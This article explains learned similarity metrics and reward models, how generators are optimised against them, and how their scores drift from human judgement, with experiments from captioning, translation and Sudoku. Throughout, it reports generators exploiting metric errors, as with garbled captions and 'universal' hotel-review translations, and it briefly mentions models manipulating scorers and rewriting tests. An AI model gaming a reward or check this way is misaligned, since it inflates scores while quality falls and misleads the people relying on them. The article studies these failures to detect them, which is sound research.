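# Optimising generated outputs against learned similarity metrics, and detecting drift from human judgement

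## What learned similarity metrics are and how generators are optimised against them

A learned similarity metric is a trained model that scores how well a caption, image, translation or recording matches its input, or matches an example that a person made. Developers built such metrics to evaluate generators, the models that produce those outputs, without paying people to judge every one. Many developers now also optimise generators against these scores, either by keeping only the highest-scoring outputs or by training the generator to score higher. The scores usually rise, but that doesn't guarantee that people would judge the new outputs to be better.

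*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), by researchers at the University of North Carolina and Adobe, describes a captioning model trained to raise a learned score of image-text similarity. For a photograph of aircraft at an airport, the trained model wrote a caption that starts "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area with fog" and ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The first half is fairly specific, but the second is not coherent English. The model learned to write this way because such captions scored well.

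### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The score in that experiment comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used a version whose embeddings have 512 numbers. Training determines what the numbers mean. It uses 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, raising the similarity of true pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones.

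"Similarity" here means cosine similarity. Picture two embeddings A and B as arrows from the same origin. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their directions affect the result. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way give 1, arrows at right angles give 0, and opposite arrows give −1.

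Cosine similarity can also compare single words. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) gives "canine", "dog" and "pet" as words with high cosine similarity. The model computes a word's embedding from the whole sentence, so "train" gets one embedding in a sentence about a railway bridge and a different one in a sentence about a runner.

CLIPScore, the metric that Hessel and colleagues proposed and the captioning team used as its reward, adds very little to this:

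CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's embedding and v is the image's. A caption whose cosine with its photograph is 0.30 has a CLIPScore of 0.75. A rewrite that raises the cosine to 0.34 scores 0.85, and a caption with a negative cosine would score 0. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and mostly saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to stretch the scores across the interval from 0 to 1. This doesn't change any rankings, but it turns a 0.04 increase in cosine into a 0.10 increase in score, which a reader may mistake for a large improvement.

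The formula also has no term for grammar or for whether the sentence is complete. Any penalty for an error like "motionn" would have to come from the embedding, and CLIP was not trained with a language-modelling objective, which would have taught it to tell fluent text from broken text.

### Word overlap, and three families of learned metric

Older automatic scores count shared words. BLEU, for years the standard in machine translation, computes the fraction of a candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a human reference. It averages over several values of n and penalises very short outputs. chrF does something similar with runs of characters. CIDEr, from captioning, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset, then computes the cosine similarity between the two lists of weighted counts. All of these are reference-based metrics, meaning that they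 compare the output with a human-made example.

Metrics that count matching word sequences, such as BLEU, handle paraphrase badly. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) compare two candidates with the reference "people like foreign cars". "People like visiting places abroad" shares two of its five words and one of its four adjacent word pairs with the reference. "Consumers prefer imported cars" shares one of its four words and no pairs. BLEU therefore scores the sentence about travel higher than the paraphrase.

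CLIPScore and BERTScore are both metrics based on embedding similarity. BERTScore compares a candidate text with a reference text by computing an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word) in each. It matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averages the cosine similarities to get recall. Matching each candidate token to the most similar reference token gives precision, and the final score combines the two. Unlike BERTScore, CLIPScore is reference-free, since it uses only the input image and the output caption.

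Developers had good reason to switch. Hessel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between metric scores and expert ratings of photo captions, where 100 is perfect agreement. CLIPScore reached 51.2 without reference captions, while CIDEr reached 43.9 and BLEU 30.8 with four or five references per image.

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are instead trained to predict human ratings. Their developers take a pre-trained language model and train it further on outputs, mostly translations, that people have scored. BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference as input. COMET also takes the source sentence, and a variant called CometKiwi works without the reference. Such metrics can learn what raters mark down, whereas an embedding metric relies on whatever notion of closeness its training produced. Zhang and colleagues, writing about earlier metrics of this type, warned that they need costly human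 judgements for each dataset and may generalise poorly to new domains.

Preference reward models, such as ImageReward, HPS and PickScore for generated images, learn from choices instead of ratings. People look at images made from the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Training then fits a score r so that score gaps predict choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

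If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a raw score from such a model means little by itself. The families overlap. HPS and PickScore are CLIP models that their developers fine-tuned on people's choices, so they still measure embedding similarity, but the fine-tuning has changed the embedding space.

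A reward model is any learned metric used as the training signal for a generator. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that evaluation metrics and reward models both judge the quality of outputs, and criticises the two research communities for seldom reading each other's work; citations from one field to the other make up fewer than 10% of the total. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward model benchmark, where the task was to pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o, but fell well behind on translations into English, at 59%. Though mixed, these results show that a metric can compete at a reward model's task. Gehrmann does not treat the two as interchangeable, since metrics tend to measure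 narrow qualities while reward models must score many kinds of task. They still share many weaknesses, so the warnings about both are relevant to anyone who tunes a generator on either.

### How a score acts on outputs

The simplest way to use a score is selection. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n outputs for one input, the metric scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the generator's weights. If a model writes four captions with CLIPScores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80, best-of-4 returns the caption that scored 0.80. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often power the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer. Selection can only return outputs that the generator already produces some of the time, and a developer who wants higher scores has to raise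 n. Two related methods are rejection sampling, which also trains the generator on the selected outputs, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, common in translation, which returns the candidate that a metric rates most similar, on average, to the other candidates.

Policy-gradient training changes the weights. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the generator, and the basic update is short:

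Δθ ∝ (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the generator, with weights θ, assigns to output y given input x. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The reward r is the metric's score, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average. The method uses only the metric's score for each output, so it works with any score, including BLEU.

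Methods differ mostly in how they set the baseline b. The captioning team used a self-critical baseline, where b is the score of a caption the model writes by always taking the most likely next word. The model writes a second caption using beam search, which keeps several partial captions as it goes, and r is that caption's score. The update uses r − b. If the beam-search caption scores 0.80 and the simple one 0.75, r − b is 0.05 and the beam-search caption becomes slightly more likely.

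Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dropped that network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, 64 of them in the original experiments, and computes each output's advantage from the group's own scores:

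A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The scores of the four captions above have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.036. The captions' advantages are −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39, so training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely. *DeepSeekMath* notes that scoring outputs relative to their group suits reward models, which are typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

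Unless all four captions tie, the formula gives a positive advantage to those that score above the group's mean, even if all four are bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.745, 0.749, 0.751 and 0.755 would produce exactly the same advantages as the original four, although a spread of 0.01 may be only error in the metric. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of these methods, cautions that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

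Credit assignment is also coarse. Lambert notes that GRPO assigns the same value to every token in an output, and the self-critical update likewise treats the caption as a unit. If a caption about rows of planes scores well but ends in "motion position area", the update makes that ending more likely along with the rest of the caption.

Differentiating through the metric is the most direct method. A learned metric is itself a neural network, so the chain rule gives the slope of its score S with respect to every number in the output, and from there with respect to the generator's weights:

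∂S/∂θ = (∂S/∂y) (∂y/∂θ)

This works readily for images and sound, where a pixel or an audio sample can change by a tiny amount. It is harder to apply to text, because there is no small step from "dog" to "cat". The method shows how to change each pixel to improve the score, so it can raise a score in far fewer steps than policy gradients, which rely only on which sampled outputs scored higher. But researchers use the same calculation to construct adversarial examples, inputs with changes too faint for people to notice that still greatly alter a network's output.

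Lambert reports that reinforcement learning such as PPO moves a generator much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection does. The measure here is KL divergence, which compares the optimised model's distribution of outputs with the starting model's.

### Goodhart's law, drift and reward hacking

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to the money supply. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997.

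For generators, the law takes the form of drift, a widening gap between the training metric's scores and human judgements as optimisation proceeds. The training metric is the one whose score is being raised, through training or selection. Because scores and human judgements rarely share a scale, the gap is easier to see when outputs are compared in pairs. If the new model's output scores higher than the old model's in 90% of pairs but people choose it in 50%, the metric shows a large improvement that human judges don't see. People may also start to prefer the old outputs. Lambert describes a typical run in which real quality first improves and then declines while the reward keeps rising.

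Reward hacking is a narrower term for raising the reward by exploiting its errors, without doing better at what it was meant to measure. According to Gehrmann, early systems trained on word-overlap scores did this by producing disfluent text full of the right words, and metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem significantly. The airport caption involved one of these later metrics, so they did not eliminate the problem.

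Drift is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the two are detected differently. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing it on new data reveals the problem. Under drift, as Lambert explains, the model has improved at what the metric measures. Scoring it on new photographs with the same metric will show the same gain. Detecting drift requires human judges or a held-out metric, meaning one that was not used in training or selection.

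So before training, someone running such an optimisation needs to understand why a metric's agreement with people breaks down when a generator is optimised against it, and to test the chosen metric against human judgement. Past results in captioning, image generation, translation and speech give some idea of what to expect. During training, they need to limit how far the generator drifts and watch both scores and outputs for signs of drift. If they use another model as the check, they need to find out how reliable it is. They then use whatever human judgements the budget allows to measure the real gain.

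## Why a metric that agrees with people stops agreeing once it is optimised

Developers usually measure a metric's agreement with people on ordinary outputs, which nobody selected for their scores. Hessel and colleagues found the correlation between CLIPScore and expert ratings this way. Optimisation replaces these outputs with the ones the metric scores highest, where the correlation may not hold, and how badly it fails depends on the metric's errors.

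### Quality plus error

Write the score of an output as

S = Q + E

where Q is the quality that people would report and E is the metric's error. An output can reach a high score through high quality or through a large positive error, and the outputs at the top usually have some of both. Choosing high scores therefore also chooses high errors, even if the errors average zero and have nothing to do with quality.

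The arithmetic is simplest when Q and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Let r be the correlation between score and quality across the generator's ordinary outputs. An output that scores z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality r × z standard deviations above average. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest of n scores, so

expected gain in score = m(n)
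expected gain in quality = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For n = 16, m(n) is about 1.77. If r is 0.3, the score rises by 1.77 of its standard deviations and quality by only 0.53 of its own.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in this normal case a rise in score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. With r = 0.3, quality accounts for r², or 9%, of the variance in scores, so 9% of the rise comes from quality and 91% from error. The selected output would outscore a fresh output from the same generator 94% of the time, but would be the better of the two only about 65% of the time.

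Quality never falls in this case, though, and with n = 1,000 the gain in quality reaches 0.97. Choosing the highest score therefore still makes sense for someone who only wants better outputs, but the rise in the score does not measure how much the outputs have improved.

### When large errors are rare

A hypothetical metric scores 999 in every 1,000 outputs exactly right. To the score of the remaining one, picked at random, it adds an error of between 50 and 150 standard deviations of quality. Its correlation with quality is again about 0.3. A second hypothetical metric makes the same rare errors, but only on outputs 3 standard deviations below average quality, and its correlation is about 0.2. The table gives the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations, from best-of-n selection with each metric.

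| n | Normal errors (r = 0.3) | Rare errors at random (r ≈ 0.3) | Rare errors on bad outputs (r ≈ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | under 0.1 | −3.0 |

At n = 16 the two faulty metrics look much better than the first, because sixteen outputs seldom include one of the rare errors. Five thousand outputs include about five, and one of those almost always gets the highest score. That output is average if the errors occur at random, which erases the gain from selection, and bad if they occur on bad outputs. Neither the correlation nor a trial at small n would have revealed the problem.

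The random errors in the table imitate a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general how such errors affect the quality of outputs selected by score. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the required score rises. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

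In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimate that when errors have thick tails, a metric correlated with quality at 0.9 can safely select only the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula implies that a metric correlated at 0.99 would remain useful until selection was stricter than about one in 50 billion.

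So it matters which kind of tail real metrics have, but direct evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language, using tens of thousands of random token sequences and, for one of them, 16,000 samples from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous plot, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest rewards. These results are mildly reassuring about the case in the middle column of the table. They do little to rule out the case in the last column, because the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that assumption.

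### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and the same example can illustrate all four.

In **regressional** Goodhart, choosing the outputs that score highest selects for the metric's error as well as for quality. If basketball players are chosen by height, the tallest candidates will be good on average but rarely the best. Any inexact metric has this problem, and it is the only problem in the normal case above. The errors that occur at random are also regressional, although they do far more damage.

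**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The metric may be a simplification that fitted well enough over the range where its developers had data, or the world may work differently outside that range. The last column of the table shows a crude version of this effect.

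**Causal** Goodhart requires an intervention. Height helps in basketball, but making players taller with high heels does not. In an example about text from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a generator trained on that reward then writes longer answers that are no better. Best-of-n selection is somewhat safer, since many of the long answers the generator already writes are long because they contain more information, whereas training can add length with or without adding information.

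**Adversarial** Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as a player who lies about his height because he knows that scouts look for it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, now covers manipulating the scoring model and rewriting tests. The other three effects are enough to make a captioning or translation model go wrong without any such strategy.

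### Where misplaced reward comes from

A reward model's worst errors can often be traced to its training data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identify three such sources of error in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They demonstrate each with Sudoku, where a program can check exactly whether a grid is valid. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and fills in the rest. A reward model trained on labelled grids estimates the probability that the result is valid, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise that estimate.

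The first cause is *noise that creates a spurious correlation*. Pang and colleagues labelled a million grids and marked 500 invalid ones as valid. All 500 ended in a 7, and no other grid did. The reward model classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted 1,000 out of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

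Spurious correlations also occur naturally, even when every label is correct. In the second Sudoku experiment, 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in their last nine cells. A reward model could do very well by checking only for such repeats, and this one reached 99.9% accuracy on test grids. Early in training, most of the generator's grids had no such repeats. They earned high rewards, but 92.8% of them were wrong.

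A similar flaw arose in translation without anyone planting it. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model to score each word of a translation, using Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. BLEU was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 after it. In another run, the overused word was "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the words in the annotated data. A sentence about countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission became one about countries "able to conduct the evidence".

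The third origin is *covariate shift*, where the generator produces outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In this case, every training grid ended in 1. The reward model accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. The reward again passed 0.8, even though fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

The same thing happened in two experiments with real text. One trained a summariser on a learned score for faithfulness to the source articles. The shortest summary in the score's training data was seven tokens long, but after reinforcement learning more than 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer, too few to contain anything unfaithful. The other experiment trained a German–English translation model on BLEURT. Its test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long sentences became more and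 more repetitive. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, so BLEURT had very few examples from which to learn that repetition is bad. Among long translations, it gave very repetitive ones an average score of 42.7 and the others 42.3. The repetition persisted even under a stronger KL penalty, a common remedy that discourages the generator from moving away from its starting point.

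Pang and colleagues designed the Sudoku traps themselves and used small models, so their results don't indicate how often such failures happen in practice. The results do show why a reward model's test accuracy is poor protection against them. The test grids came from the same source as the training grids, so they included almost none of the outputs that later caused the failures.

### Outputs that score well for almost any input

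The most extreme errors occur on outputs that score well whatever the input is. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found such outputs using minimum risk training. The translation model proposes a set of candidates for each sentence, 12 in their experiments, and training shifts probability towards those the metric scores higher.

An English–German model trained to maximise BLEURT began to translate unrelated English sentences as the same German hotel review. The review starts roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent" and then praises the staff with a garbled word, something like "helphelpful". Two versions of it, which differ by one capital letter, made up more than a third of the output for the 3,003 test sentences. This "universal translation" scores 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.87 against the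 reference "123". During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, also had universal translations. The German–English model trained to maximise BARTScore produced long strings of "Mallorca!".

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation corpus, which contains many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy for the generator to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data shared the bias. The failure also depended on the language. When the model translated into English, training on BLEURT raised several other metrics as well. Training the English–German model on COMET caused no collapse, though BLEU fell by 15%. All of this showed up in other metrics, but some metrics are better checks than others. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same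 pre-trained model, such as BLEURT and BERTScore, tend to move together, which makes them weaker checks on each other.

Embedding spaces have a related weakness, called *hubness*, even before any optimisation. A few points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, including points with unrelated content. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this through density. Most points have their nearest neighbours on the side where the data is denser, so points in dense regions are nearest neighbours more often. In a high-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, the points slightly nearer the centre are a little closer to the other points.

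The basic measure is the k-occurrence of a point, the number of other points that count it among their k nearest neighbours. Its average over a dataset is exactly k. Two summaries follow from it:

- **Top-1% ratio:** the average k-occurrence of the most frequent 1% of points, divided by k. Without hubness it is slightly above 2.
- **Antihub share:** the fraction of points that are nobody's near neighbour. Without hubness it is below 1%.

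Salvy and colleagues computed both measures with k = 5 for four image encoders and one audio encoder, and found hubness in all of them. Among the image results, hubness was mildest for ImageNet photographs embedded with DINOv2, with a ratio of 4.4 and 10% antihubs. It was worst for bedroom photographs embedded with the older network VGG16, with a ratio of 16.6 and 31% antihubs. Music embedded with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, had a ratio of 4.9 and 9% antihubs. Scaling every embedding to the same length, which is in effect what cosine similarity does, reduced the hubness but did not remove it.

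An output near a hub could look like a close match for many different inputs. Salvy and colleagues did not train anything against these distances or measure CLIP, so they did not test whether optimisation drives generators towards hubs. Hubness is a reason to check an embedding metric for such outputs, but it does not prove that they exist.

### How far a generator can move before quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured such a failure from start to finish. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model. They then optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

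They expressed the results in terms of KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection it needs no experiment:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, n = 16 gives 1.8, n = 1,000 gives 5.9 and n = 60,000 gives 10.0. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

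Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or n of about 1,400. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

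Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart, described above, because with normal errors the gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence and never turns down. The downturn must have another cause, and they attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, also described above. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so a safe limit found for one method can't be applied to the other.

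These experiments are now history, but the curves have held up in part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. What Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly was the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for it. If the proxy's training data contains M comparisons and the generator may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

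√(min(log M, K))

The generator's improvement is capped by the lower of two limits. The first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, K. The second depends on the number of comparisons, M. These cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the generator can do no better than pick the best of those. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

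In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. Over that range √(log M) grows by only 40%, so 500 times as much data brings a modest improvement. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Formulas proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. Log M without the square root fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better in two of the noisy runs.

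The formula gives the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it. As in the 2022 work, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to later work. Neither set of curves therefore shows the effect of the gold reward model's own errors in representing human judgement.

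## Testing a metric against human judgement before optimising it

A developer who is about to tune a real generator needs to know whether the metric tracks human judgement on this task, so another reward model can't replace human raters as it did in the over-optimisation experiments. The test requires human ratings, a decision about which level of agreement matters, a statistic to measure it, and then a set of deliberately damaged outputs.

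### Collecting the ratings

Inconsistent raters make any metric look bad, so the raters need testing before the metric does. In *VCRScore*, Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma (2024) had four people rate six captions for each of 100 photographs on a five-point scale, then rate all 600 captions again three months later. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Comparing each rater's two sets of scores gave an alpha of 0.76 to 0.83 for three raters but only 0.48 for the fourth. Alpha across all four was 0.64, and would have been 0.71 without the inconsistent rater, but the researchers valued the extra data more than the higher agreement. Dropping that rater seems at least as defensible, since someone who can't reproduce their own scores adds a good deal of noise.

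Written rules leave less room for personal taste. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) scored captions from 1 to 5 on precision (whether everything in the caption is true of the picture) and recall (whether the caption covers what matters in the picture). They averaged the two scores and deducted points for faulty English, padding and remarks on people's looks. The raters did not know who or what had written each caption. Agreement between the two raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, although the second rater corrected the first rater's scores instead of scoring independently.

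Rating scales work less well for long outputs. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked raters to score detailed captions from 1 to 5. Most of the captions covered the main content of the image, so raters struggled to grade them and often disagreed. The team switched to asking which of two captions was better, and when different people judged the same 400 pairs, they agreed 78% of the time. The 6,522 judgements took an average of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours in total.

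The rated outputs should resemble the ones the developer wants to improve. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with people's choices between pairs of news captions and found that it agreed with them only 65% of the time. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, agreed 93% of the time. News captions name people and occasions that a viewer can't confirm from the picture alone. The raters were also choosing the caption closer to the published one, which favours metrics that use a reference.

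### Segment level and system level

A metric can agree with human judgement at the segment level, on individual outputs such as two captions of the same image, or at the system level, on how generators rank by their average scores. In this invented example, people and two metrics score the captions that systems A and B wrote for four images.

| Image | People: A | People: B | Metric P: A | Metric P: B | Metric Q: A | Metric Q: B |
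|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 3.50 | 3.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Metric P scores the better caption higher for all four images, but it wrongly ranks system A first overall because its scores understate how bad A's fourth caption is. Metric Q misranks the captions for images 1 and 2 but ranks the systems correctly.

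Best-of-n selection and GRPO compare outputs for the same input, so they depend on the metric's segment-level agreement with human judgement. A claim that the tuned generator beats the old one depends on system-level agreement. Published segment-level figures are often computed on captions of many images by many systems, and the quality of these captions ranges from flawless to irrelevant. One generator's candidates for one input usually differ far less in quality, so a developer should compute agreement on those as well.

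In practice, too, a metric can agree with people more often on pairs of captions but rank whole models less accurately. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a metric matched a person's judgement of a pair (first better, second better, or tie). METEOR matched 57.6% of the time and VDC-Score 55.7%. VDC-Score turns the reference caption into questions and has a language model check the new caption against them. Choosing the longer caption did better than either metric, at 58.5%. The order reversed when they ranked whole models. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.89 for VDC-Score, 0.79 for METEOR and 0.71 for length. Cheng and colleagues attribute METEOR's weakness to systematic bias. It scores some models too high and others too low, and these errors don't average out over many captions.

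### Three statistics

Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters put the same output ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n outputs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four outputs make six pairs, so five concordant pairs and one discordant pair give a τ of 0.67. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means the metric orders 75% of pairs as people do. Short rating scales produce many ties, though, and the variants τ_b and τ_c handle them differently, so their values are not comparable. Captioning papers usually multiply τ by 100.

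Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people, leaving out pairs that people scored as equal. Translation researchers mostly compute it on pairs of systems. It treats a negligible difference between two systems just like a large one, which soft pairwise accuracy corrects:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Each p is a p-value for the claim that the second system of the pair is better than the first. A permutation test produces it by randomly swapping the two systems' scores many times and counting how often the second system's lead is at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value is strong evidence for the claim. If p is 0.48 from the human ratings and 0.53 from the metric, neither shows a real difference, but the ratings put the second system narrowly ahead and the metric puts the first ahead. Pairwise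 accuracy counts this pair as an error, while the soft version gives it 0.95. If p is 0.01 from the ratings and 0.41 from the metric, pairwise accuracy gives full credit, but the soft version gives only 0.60 because the metric barely detects a difference that is clear in the ratings.

### How the choice of systems changes the answer

One very bad system can make a useless metric appear to agree closely with human judgement. Suppose four good systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83 and metric scores of 72, 74, 71 and 73. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0. Adding a broken system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 50 raises it to 0.99, although the metric still ranks the good systems no better than chance. Kendall's tau is less sensitive to the outlier but still rises from 0 to 0.4, and pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 70%.

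Pairs of systems that differ widely in quality can inflate a metric's agreement with human judgement. Recomputing the agreement without the weakest system exposes this, as does grouping pairs by the size of the quality gap. Cheng and colleagues grouped pairs this way with GPT-4o as the judge. Its verdicts matched people's 74% of the time for the most unequal pairs of models and 56% for the closest. Agreement between people also fell, from 81% to 62%. A generator before and after tuning may well be a close pair.

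System-level correlations are hard to trust when they are computed from few systems. Hessel and colleagues reported system-level correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 for CLIPScore but had doubts about them because they came from only 12 systems. Kasai and colleagues had five systems and considered a system-level correlation uninformative.

The mix of systems can also favour metrics that measure one kind of quality. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) studied this in machine translation in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*. They used data from WMT, a yearly evaluation campaign in which experts mark each error and its severity, and the errors add up to a penalty. They split this penalty into one part for adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning of the source) and one for fluency (whether it is grammatical and natural). In five datasets from 2023 and 2024, the two parts disagreed about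 which system was better in 26% to 33% of system pairs, and a metric that gives one score can match only one part on such a pair.

The systems in these datasets happened to differ more in adequacy (average variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12). The overall human ranking therefore agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%, which favours metrics that mostly track adequacy.

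To see how much this mattered, Shayegh and colleagues assembled artificial systems from the existing translations. One received the most adequate translation of every sentence, the next received the second most adequate, and so on. They built a second group the same way, ranking the translations by fluency instead. Among these systems, CometKiwi XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics by pairwise accuracy, and a version of MetricX they had trained rose from seventh to third.

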